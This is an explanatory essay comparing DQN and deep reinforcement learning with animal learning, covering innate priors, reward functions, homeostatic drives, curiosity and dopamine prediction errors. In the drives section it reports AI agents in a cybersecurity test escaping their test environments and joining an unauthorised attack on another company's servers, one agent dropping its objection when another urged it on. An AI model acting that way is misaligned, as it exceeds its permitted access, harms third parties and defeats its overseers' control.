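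Four chicks per group is very few, although each completed more than 1,600 trials on average and the individual results were all in the same direction. A more serious worry is that a chick might go to the place where it last saw the object without expecting anything to be there. An earlier experiment in the same study is some evidence against this. It used eight other chicks that had never seen one object hide another. In some of their tests, a barrier slid to the middle of the room, covered the object and carried it back to the side. Seven of the eight preferred that barrier, though they had last seen the object in the middle. But a chick that followed whichever barrier had moved would also have passed, and the chicks from the unnatural world didn't take this test.

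Experience can weaken this expectation. Chicks that grow up with an object that visibly jumps from place to place have poorer object permanence. Other inborn tendencies are weaker still. Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort argue in *Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience* (2026) that newborn animals can combine several slight preferences to make good choices. A chick that always approached anything in its mother's colours would often make mistakes. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026) explains that a reddish colour, upward movement and changes of speed together predict a hen much better than any one of them does alone.

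### Could generic learning explain it?

Justin Wood, the first author of the chick study, has since defended a position that seems to conflict with it. In *Solving the origins of knowledge* (2025), he reports putting generic neural networks into virtual animals and raising them in copies of real animals' surroundings. The networks had no built-in knowledge and learned by reducing their errors in predicting what came next. According to Wood, they developed the same object recognition skills as chicks, and virtual fish learned to swim in shoals. A fish can predict its neighbours better if it stays close and moves with them, so shoaling reduces its errors without any instinct for company. A skill can therefore appear early and reliably in every member of a species because they all have similar bodies and similar first experiences.

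This weakens any argument that knowledge must be inherited just because it appears early. It is a weaker objection to the deer mouse evidence, because those mice dug like their biological parents even though other parents raised them. The chicks raised in the unnatural world are also a problem for it, because a learner that only reduced its prediction errors after hatching should have learned where the object would reappear.

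Wood's two positions are compatible if the chicks learn their expectation before they hatch, as the chick study suggests. Retinal waves could train the visual system on patches that move continuously, and the end of a critical period, when some circuits become harder to change, could then preserve what it learned. In that case the expectation would be present at hatching without any gene for it, and the genome would only have to provide the waves, the learning rule and the timing. A good test would be to train a network on simulated waves, reduce its capacity to change, then train it in the unnatural world and see which barrier it approaches.

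DQN would be poorly suited to the chicks' test because, a quarter of a second after the object disappeared, its input would no longer show which barrier hid the object, unless the agent's own position revealed it.

### What adult players bring

Adults bring to a game both what they had at birth and what they have learned since. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps. They designed a game similar to Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then changed its appearance in ways that removed familiar cues but kept the layout and the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

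| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects disguised as things with the opposite meaning, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
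| Real objects hidden among many coloured blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed together | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key or a ladder is for helped, but knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating helped more. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original version, but only 42 of the 120 did in the version with plain blocks. Many people gave up on the hardest version, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the average time of 20 minutes probably understates how hard it was.

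To check whether the changes had simply made the pictures more confusing for any learner, the team also trained a reinforcement learning agent. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agent, which rewarded itself for encountering things it couldn't predict. In the smaller game's normal form, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent needed about 4 million. Removing the meanings of objects, their distinctness or the cues to where one can walk made no significant difference to the agent. But it took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in preference for visual similarity, so the agent wasn't quite a blank slate.

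The removed cues don't explain the whole difference between people and the agent. The players' 20 minutes comes to some 60,000 key presses, at about 3,000 a minute, far fewer than the agent needed for an easier game. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left, and they may also learn in better ways.

The experiment also doesn't show which of the players' assumptions were innate. Some, such as that keys open doors, must be learned. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most helpful assumptions tend to appear earliest in childhood. Infants have a basic concept of objects by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, whereas rapid recognition of particular objects comes at around 18 to 24 months. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on one game and a few categories.

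Such assumptions can also mislead people. In another of the team's games, a robot could reach a princess or explore a space that looked empty but contained hidden rewards. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it wandered through the space.

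## The score and an animal's rewards

The people who headed straight for the princess had to guess what the game would reward, but DQN doesn't, because a program outside its network calculates the reward and passes it on. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a single number that the learner receives after an action, and the reward function is the rule that determines this number. The theory places almost no restrictions on this rule.

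An animal's brain has to work out how rewarding something is, because the animal isn't given a reward as a number. When a rat finds food, for example, how rewarding the food is depends partly on how long ago the rat last ate.

### What clipping does to the score

DQN's reward is the change in the score, clipped to between −1 and 1. Some games give points in ones and others in thousands, which makes it hard to find one size of weight adjustment that suits them all. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) measured the effect of clipping in Double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects its overestimates. The typical size of the gradients, which determine how far the weights move, varied across games by a factor of more than a million without clipping and almost ten thousand with it.

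The disadvantage of clipping is that the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, by the paper's count, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100. After clipping, each is worth 1, so an agent that could either eat three pellets or catch one ghost would choose the pellets. The agent trained with clipping showed no more interest in ghosts than in pellets. When the researchers replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that rescales the learning targets to a standard range, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

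Clipping usually does less harm than this example suggests, because collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to be a good strategy in many Atari games (*Return-based Scaling*, 2021). Later agents, including Agent57, learn from unclipped rewards and compress the large values instead (*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

DQN therefore learns from one quantity, the clipped score, while its designers judge it by another, the full score.

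### Rewards shaped by evolution

For animals, too, what they learn from differs from what evolution selects for. Evolution favours animals that reproduce successfully, but an animal has to learn what to eat long before its number of descendants is known. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, propose that evolution builds in rewards that guide learning during the animal's life. They define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across the environments it might be born into.

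They tested this idea with simulated animals on a grid of 36 squares. One corner always had food and another always had water, but the corners differed between animals. An animal gained one point of fitness for each time step it wasn't hungry, and hunger returned one step after each meal. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. The animals learned by Q-learning, with the same discount factor as DQN, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

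The team tried 3,240 reward functions. The obvious choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very badly. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst, although thirst didn't reduce fitness directly. The penalty worked best when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry alone. Some other functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the animals didn't eat often enough.

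In another experiment, boxes contained food only in the second half of each animal's life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could get the food as soon as it appeared. Animals with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

These results show that a good reward can differ from the goal it serves, but not that evolution would find such rewards, because the researchers tried every combination on a list. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to evolution by simulating births and deaths. Rewards for movement evolved to be smaller when food was scarcer or moved from time to time. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because an animal with almost any reward function could survive.

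Singh and colleagues also object to the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from the outside world. The outside world supplies an animal with food, but a system inside the animal, such as its dopamine system, produces the reward signal. They therefore draw the learner's boundary inside the animal and treat the rest of its body and brain as part of the learner's environment.

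If the computation of reward is treated as outside the learner, DQN looks more like an animal, since both receive their reward from something else. The remaining difference is that an animal's reward depends on its bodily state. DQN has no such state, so an extra point gives it a reward of 1 whether it has just scored a thousand points or none.

### How hunger changes the value of food

Clark Hull's drive theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, held that an outcome is rewarding when it reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to their ideal levels, or setpoints. The drive D measures how far the body is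 from all its setpoints:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

h₁ is the current level of one quantity, such as stored energy, and h₁* is its setpoint. The numbers n and m control how quickly the drive grows as the body moves away from its setpoints, and the theory requires n > m > 1. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortage. The table gives the reward for a meal that supplies 2 units of energy.

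| State of the animal | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units short of energy | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 units short of energy | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| No shortage | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 3 units short of energy and 10 units short of water | 100.4 | 100.0 | 0.4 |

The same meal is worth more than four times as much to the very hungry animal as to the slightly hungry one, and it is unpleasant to an animal that is full. Severe thirst makes the meal almost worthless. These effects agree with experiments in which hungrier rats worked harder for food and a strong need suppressed interest in unrelated rewards.

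Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal maximising these rewards keeps its total discounted distance from the setpoints as small as possible. The proof requires discounting, because without it the drops and rises in drive cancel out and total reward depends only on the first and last states. An animal that starved for a week and then recovered would collect the same total reward as one that ate regularly.

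The theory can also explain behaviour that prevents a need from arising. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days, the drop gradually disappeared. When the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. Hull's theory had trouble explaining this because the animals had no need to reduce when the signal came, but a learner that values future rewards can act before the need exists.

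Other results show that reducing a need isn't enough to reward an animal. Experimenters taught thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, then switched the water to a yellow key. Animals that received the water in their mouths soon switched to the yellow key. Those that received it through a tube into the stomach never did, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate what food or drink will do for the body, and bases the reward on this estimate. On this account, saccharin can be rewarding because its sweetness makes the brain expect calories.

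Experiments with mice suggest that such estimates can change with experience. Knowable Magazine's *neurons that make us feel hangry* describes AgRP neurons, whose activity promotes eating. When researchers switched these neurons on with light, a mouse that had eaten plenty woke up and ate more. An artificially sweetened, calorie-free gel quieted the neurons at first, but less and less as the mice learned that it contained no nutrients.

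Overeating is harder to fit into the theory. Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus for eating very tasty food, however full the animal is. With this bonus, their simulated animals overeat as real ones do, but part of the reward no longer depends on what the animal needs.

### Latent learning

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik found evidence that rats can learn without reward. They put three groups of rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. Another never found any and improved only slightly. The third found food for the first time on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows that by day 12 these rats were doing as well as those that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to use it until the food appeared.

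The slight improvement without food suggests that something else, perhaps being let out of the maze, was mildly rewarding. But such a small reward doesn't explain the sudden change after a single meal.

A simple Q-learner whose values all started at zero would have learned nothing in the first ten days, and after day 11 it would have needed many more trips for value to spread back to the start. DQN might do somewhat better, because it also stores unrewarded moves and could pass the value of the food back along them during training. However, it would also have stored ten visits to an empty goal box. A model-based learner fits the result better, because it can learn where each turn leads without any reward and then plan a route once there is food.

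### Taste aversion

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling published an experiment in which each time rats licked flavoured water, they set off a flash and a click. Some rats later became ill from X-rays or a drug, and others received an electric shock to the feet. The experimenters then tested the flavour separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided only the flavour, while the shocked rats avoided only the flash and click.

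All the rats had been given the same signals, so experience in the experiment can't explain why they associated illness with taste and pain with sights and sounds. DQN's rewards aren't divided into kinds like illness and pain. Its learning rule treats a loss of 1 the same way whatever caused it, and any part of the screen can come to predict that loss.

Garcia and his colleagues also found that rats could learn to avoid a taste when the illness began as much as an hour later. By Thorndike's own estimate, his cats would hardly have learned over such a delay, and DQN's discounting would give an event that far away almost no weight. A designer could choose a discount factor closer to 1, but then everything that happened during the hour would be a possible cause. Rats have fewer possible causes to consider because they tend to associate illness with food or drink.

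### Instinctive drift

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described animals that learned tricks for food and then got worse at them. A raccoon learned to put one coin in a box. When it had to deposit two, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go, much as raccoons handle food.

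Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. After some weeks or months, they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Making a pig hungrier didn't help. One eventually worked so slowly that it didn't earn enough to eat. The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because the learned behaviour drifted towards what the species does naturally with food.

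The Brelands were reporting on their work as trainers, not on controlled experiments, but they saw the pattern repeatedly and in several species. Q-learning should produce the opposite pattern, because it discounts later rewards and so practice should have made the pigs more direct. A common explanation is that the coins came to predict food and the pigs then treated them as food, so that classical conditioning interfered with instrumental learning.

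### Curiosity as a reward

Animals also work for things that meet no obvious bodily need. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys spent hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) describes hungry rats that explored unfamiliar places instead of eating and crossed electrified grids to reach new ones.

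The paper concludes that evolution made exploration a reward in its own right, like food, and doubts that animals explore only because exploring has led to food before. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. The chance to explore also stays rewarding when no food follows, whereas a signal that merely predicts food loses its appeal.

Programmers give artificial agents a similar intrinsic motivation by adding a second reward to the score. One method counts how often the agent has been in each situation and gives a bonus of, for example, 1/√N on the Nth visit, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Almost every screen in a video game is new, so the program has to treat similar screens as the same situation or estimate how familiar each screen is.

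Another method trains a second network to predict what the agent will observe next and rewards the agent with the squared prediction error. If the network predicts 0.2 for some feature of the next screen and the actual value is 0.9, the agent receives 0.7² = 0.49. As the predictions improve, this reward shrinks and the agent moves on to something less familiar. Researchers have also trained artificial chicks with curiosity rewards.

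Such rewards help with the problem that made DQN fail at Montezuma's Revenge, because they give the agent something to learn from before it scores its first point. Agent57's novelty bonus did this. But curiosity doesn't make learning fast. The agent that Dubey and colleagues trained also received rewards for surprises, and it still needed far more practice than people did.

Curiosity rewards can also misdirect an agent. An agent rewarded for prediction errors could stay in front of a television showing random static indefinitely, because the static is never predictable. Some methods reduce this problem by predicting only what the agent's actions can affect. Even then, the agent needs another signal, such as the score, to learn which new things matter.

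### A few drives and a large brain

Zador applies the idea of drives to current AI systems in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). He starts with an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test. They broke out of their separate test environments, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they shouldn't do unauthorised harm, but went back to work when another agent urged it to continue.

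Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but didn't care. By his functional definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if something inside it represents that fact, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. He argues that AI safety can learn from biological brains because a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

Tolman and Honzik's rats illustrate the distinction. They knew the way through the maze before day 11, but this knowledge made little difference to what they did until there was food. DQN doesn't store comparable knowledge for later use. Its network learns only to estimate future score, so if the designers started rewarding the agent for losing points, it would have to learn new values for nearly every situation.

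Drives can take control of behaviour. Hungry vicuñas, relatives of the llama, sometimes risk being caught by pumas to get food, as The Transmitter reports elsewhere. But a drive can keep control of behaviour and still be dangerous, as this example and animals that overeat both show. Zador's definition of caring also leaves out how strong or lasting the effect has to be. A few of the OpenAI agents walked away, so by his definition the rule mattered to them. It also mattered, though only briefly, to the agent that objected and then carried on.

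### Can every drive be a reward function?

Defenders of reinforcement learning can reply that the theory can accommodate all of this. Hunger can be part of the state, and food can earn a larger reward when the animal is hungry. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies this approach to feeding. Curiosity can be added to the reward as another term. Singh and colleagues count it as a strength that the theory doesn't specify where rewards come from, because it can then cover bodily needs, addictive drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain.

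The reply is correct, but the theory still doesn't explain the rewards themselves, which Singh and colleagues also call a weakness. The learning algorithm doesn't determine what the animal finds rewarding, so someone has to specify it. If any reward rule is allowed, one can be found to fit any behaviour after the fact. A theorist could say that the Brelands' pigs found pushing coins along the ground more rewarding than food. That would describe the pigs' behaviour, but it wouldn't have predicted it or explained why it appeared only after weeks of training. Keramati and Gutkin's theory avoids this circularity where it ties reward to bodily quantities that an experimenter can measure separately.

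A reward function doesn't fully explain the classic experiments either. The rats in the maze needed a way to learn without reward, and Garcia's rats needed a tendency to connect illness with taste, both of which belong to the learner rather than its rewards. Researchers also disagree about whether one number can represent several competing goals. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) addresses this dispute by comparing reward with evolutionary fitness, but considers it a more fundamental gap that reinforcement learning has no formal account of what makes something an agent. The paper looks for one in the physics of how living things sustain and copy themselves.

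## Prediction errors in the agent and in dopamine neurons

A thirsty monkey has to learn which events predict juice. DQN learns to predict future reward using the temporal-difference error, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of what comes next, minus the value it had predicted. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in much the same pattern as this error. This is the best-supported similarity between the agent and animals, but some researchers who measure dopamine now argue that dopamine follows a different rule.

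### The error over repeated trials

Suppose a light comes on and a monkey gets a drop of juice two seconds later. The monkey doesn't have to do anything, so a learner in its place needs only a value for each moment, not for each action. This learner stores two values, one for the moment the light comes on and one for a second later. Both start at 0, and the juice is worth 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the learner doesn't discount, and it corrects each value by half the error that follows.

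On the first trial, the only error is 1 − 0 = 1, when the juice arrives. This raises the value of the halfway point to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the halfway point causes an error of 0.5, because that point now has a higher value than the light. The light's value rises to 0.25, and the juice causes an error of 0.5. The table shows how the errors change.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error halfway | Error when the juice is due |
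|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 11, without juice | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

By the tenth trial, almost all of the error occurs when the light comes on. It stays there because nothing earlier predicts the light's timing. On trial 11, the learner predicts a reward of about 1 and receives none, so the error is about −1.

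### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this error with recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrain of macaques. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), most of the recorded neurons (55 to 80%) fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for reward appeared, and less when an expected reward didn't come. A fully expected reward didn't change their firing. The first, tenth and eleventh trials in the table show the same pattern.

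The match between the agent's prediction errors and the activity of dopamine neurons is more informative than the match between DQN's layers and the visual cortex. Engineers had copied the layout of such networks from the cortex, but Sutton and Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s as an extension of Rescorla and Wagner's model, before anyone had connected it with dopamine.

Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning. They used blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in rats. If a rat has fully learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light because the food is no longer a surprise and there is no error to learn from. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues ran a blocking experiment in which they activated rats' dopamine neurons with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons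 respond to light. The rats then learned about the added cue. Other researchers imitated negative errors by inhibiting dopamine neurons.

Dopamine neurons respond as a surprising event happens. Because DQN learns from replayed transitions, it may calculate the prediction error for an event much later, and more than once.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In ordinary temporal-difference learning, a value is an average. If a cue leads to 10 drops of juice half the time and to none otherwise, its value settles at 5. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps many predictions for the same cue, which differ in how much weight they give to good and bad surprises.

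Suppose 10 drops of juice and no juice are equally likely. A prediction that moves three times as far after a positive error as after an equally large negative one settles at 7.5 drops. There, 10 drops cause an error of 2.5, which counts triple, and no juice causes an error of −7.5, so the upward and downward steps balance. A prediction with the opposite bias settles at 2.5 drops. If 5 drops now arrive, the error is −2.5 for the higher prediction and +2.5 for the lower one. A large set of predictions with different biases describes the whole range of likely outcomes, not just their average.

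This method came from artificial intelligence, where it has at least doubled the performance of some deep reinforcement learning systems. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) used a version of DQN with 200 value predictors to play Atari games. They then looked for the same arrangement in earlier recordings from the midbrains of mice.

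In one task, mice received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, without knowing which was coming. Dopamine neurons switched from firing less to firing more at different amounts, whereas they would all have switched at about the same amount if they carried the same error. After 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. A neuron's switching point in one half of the data predicted its switching point in the other half, so the differences were not just noise. These differences also appeared among neurons from a single mouse.

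In a second task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, ten were significantly optimistic, responding to the 50% smell more as they did to the 90% smell, and nine were significantly pessimistic, responding to it more as they did to the 10% smell. Chance alone would have produced about three such neurons in total.

Neurons could differ in these ways for many reasons, but those that responded more steeply to gains than to losses also had higher switching points, as the balancing of steps requires. This correlation is stronger evidence for the distributional account than the differences alone. Dabney and colleagues also used the switching points and slopes together to reconstruct several peaks in the actual distribution of rewards. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate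 cortex, a frontal brain region.

The 2015 agent learned only one value for each action, so it resembles the mouse less in this respect than its distributional successors do. But Dabney and colleagues didn't test whether mice use the extra information to choose actions. In Atari agents, part of the gain from learning distributions comes from better representations, and recordings of dopamine neurons can't show whether mice benefit in the same way.

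### Learning backwards from the reward

The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* gives the example of someone who becomes nauseous after eating at a new restaurant, thinks back to what might have caused the illness, and then avoids the restaurant. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that animals also learn about rewards by working backward to their causes. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), when something important happens, the animal checks which events came before it more often than chance would explain, and dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

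The animal can turn this backward-looking knowledge into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 20 tones in an hour and gets 10 drops of sugar water, each after a tone. The probability that a tone preceded a given drop, p(cue | reward), is then 1. The ratio of drops to tones is 0.5, so the probability that a tone is followed by a drop is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

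In most experiments, this model and the temporal-difference error lead to similar predictions about dopamine, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests where the predictions differ. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, which receives signals from midbrain dopamine neurons and is where support for the error theory was strongest.

In one test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, although the prediction error should have been largest at first, when the mice least expected the drops. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't have to learn that sugar was good.

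In another test, Jeong and colleagues looked for the error moving backwards from the reward to the cue, as it does in the middle column of the table. They found no such movement, although another group had reported it the same year. They also inhibited dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward. This prevented learning in their temporal-difference simulation, but all the mice learned. When the cue stopped leading to sugar, it kept triggering dopamine long after the mice had stopped licking in response to it, whereas a simple temporal-difference learner would have lowered the cue's value to zero.

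The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay from a laboratory that defends the error theory, replies that these tests rule out only simple versions of temporal-difference learning. It describes a 2020 experiment in which mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward. Dopamine rose briefly when the researchers teleported a mouse closer to the reward and fell briefly when they teleported it further away. The temporal-difference error should do the same, since it tracks changes in value. The essay says that ANCCR doesn't reproduce this result, and that it needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine falls further when a very likely reward fails to come than when an unlikely one does.

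Critics argue that temporal-difference learning has become too flexible to test. For example, dopamine sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though a learner that has corrected its values should have no prediction error. Theorists can explain these ramps by changing the model, but the changes don't always fit other experiments. They can also choose freely how the model divides the world into states, and different choices can produce different errors.

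### Extra rewards with and without a cue

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the two accounts by giving mice extra rewards. Mice that got them without warning began to lick less after the original cue, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a separate cue preceded each extra reward, licking and the dopamine response to the original cue did not change.

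On the simplest backward-looking account, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the association, because the original cue then precedes a smaller share of all rewards. A temporal-difference model can explain the difference if it also assigns value to the time between trials. A learner can credit unannounced rewards only to that waiting time. If waiting comes to be worth 0.4 and the cue is still worth 1, the cue's arrival causes an error of 0.6 instead of 1. When the extra rewards have their own cue, the learner can credit them to that cue instead of to the waiting time.

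The researchers had to choose a suitable way to represent the waiting time, and critics object to this flexibility. But when the researchers trained neural networks by temporal-difference learning, the networks developed representations similar to those of the best hand-designed model.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have come to treat the two cues as equivalent because both led to the same reward. If so, every reward still followed what the mice treated as the same cue, and the association wouldn't weaken. Experimenters could test this possibility by pairing the second cue with a different reward. Until they do, the backward-looking account also needs an added assumption to fit the data.

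### A circuit that computes differences

A theory can match dopamine recordings without showing how the brain would calculate the error. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the calculation in the connections between the striatum, a large structure that includes the nucleus accumbens, and the dopamine neurons that send signals to it.

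In the first experiment, mice smelled an odour and then, on three quarters of trials, received a pulse of light instead of a reward. The light activated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Over days of training, the odour began to trigger dopamine release, and dopamine dipped when the pulse didn't come. The odour also began to activate D1 neurons, a type of striatal neuron named after its dopamine receptor. These neurons stayed active until the pulse was due but didn't respond to the pulse itself, as one would expect if their activity were a prediction.

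The team then activated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, using seven patterns of light pulses. Dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the D1 neurons switched on and paused when the D1 neurons switched off. During steady stimulation, the dopamine neurons' firing settled slightly below its normal rate, which fits a learner that discounts the future. If the value stays at 10 and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.9, every step causes an error of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, because the reward is no closer than before. A model that responded only to changes, without discounting, fitted the data less well.

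Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second from these responses. Two earlier studies of mice performing tasks estimated 0.56 and about 0.9. DQN's factor of 0.99 per decision is equivalent to about 0.86 per second of play, so a point scored five seconds later still counts for almost half its value. At 0.53 per second, it would count for about 4%. Learners with similar equations can therefore differ greatly in how far ahead they look.

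The circuit also matters for natural rewards. When the team used a drug to silence part of the nucleus accumbens in mice, dopamine neurons responded much more strongly to water that followed a predictive odour. Their response to water delivered without the odour didn't change. The drug apparently removed the prediction that normally reduces the response to an expected reward.

In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw says the finding supports the error theory. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, says it doesn't completely rule out his model, which also involves calculating a difference. Kauê Costa would like to see whether activating the circuit changes an animal's choices. Their caution is reasonable, since the learned responses in the odour experiment were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The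 existence of a circuit that can compute a temporal difference is good evidence that the brain uses one, but it doesn't show how much an animal learns from each error.

### The time between rewards

That amount seems to depend on how often rewards come. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and gave them a drop of sugar water shortly afterwards. They varied the wait before the next tone between groups and counted how many pairings the mice needed before they began to lick in anticipation.

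| Wait between trials | Pairings per day | Pairings needed to learn | Pairings multiplied by wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 50 | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards were 30 seconds to 10 minutes apart, the mice took about the same total time to learn, however many pairings of tone and reward they had. Spacing rewards ten times further apart made each pairing ten times as effective, so nine out of ten pairings in the one-minute group added nothing. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after an average of 36 pairings in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group. The rule did not hold when rewards were an hour apart, a spacing at which it predicted learning after 1.3 pairings. Learning from electric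 shocks was similar to learning from rewards, in that mice given shocks three times as far apart needed a third as many.

Other groups of mice helped rule out simpler explanations. One group had just six pairings a day, a minute apart, and learned as slowly per pairing as the original one-minute group. Keeping the mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards didn't speed up learning. Mice in a ten-minute group that also heard an unrewarded tone about every minute still learned quickly, so the number of sounds didn't explain the difference. Unannounced drops of chocolate milk between pairings slowed learning only slightly, which suggests that the time between rewards of the same kind matters most.

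Mice that got sugar after only half of the tones learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as mice that got sugar every time, so both groups had heard about the same number of tones. When only one tone in ten led to sugar, the dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards.

A standard temporal-difference learner doesn't behave like this. It changes its values by a fixed fraction of each error, so the number of errors matters, and the time between rewards doesn't directly affect the size of each correction. In the example with the light and the juice, ten trials bring the light's value to 0.99 whether they take ten minutes or ten hours. Burke and colleagues also simulated a version in which the waiting time can gain value, which gives longer waits some advantage. Even the best-fitting version still needed more total time to learn when rewards were further apart.

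DQN's updates don't depend on the time since the last reward either. If the same rewarded event occurred a tenth as often in a game, DQN's memory would contain about a tenth as many examples, and the network would train on them about a tenth as often. An hour of play would then teach it less about the event, whereas the mice learned as much in an hour from the rarer rewards. Burke and colleagues simulated simpler learners, so this is an inference from DQN's design, which has no mechanism for learning more from each reward when rewards are rarer.

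The backward-looking model explains the rule more naturally. A mouse that judges from the last hour whether tones precede sugar has 60 rewards to consider if they come every minute, but only six if they come every ten minutes. Each of the six is a sixth of the evidence rather than a sixtieth, so it should change the mouse's estimate ten times as much. Burke and colleagues tried giving a temporal-difference learner the same rule by making its corrections larger when rewards are rarer. This improved the fit, but the total times were still wrong. They also point out that temporal-difference learning gives no reason for the change.

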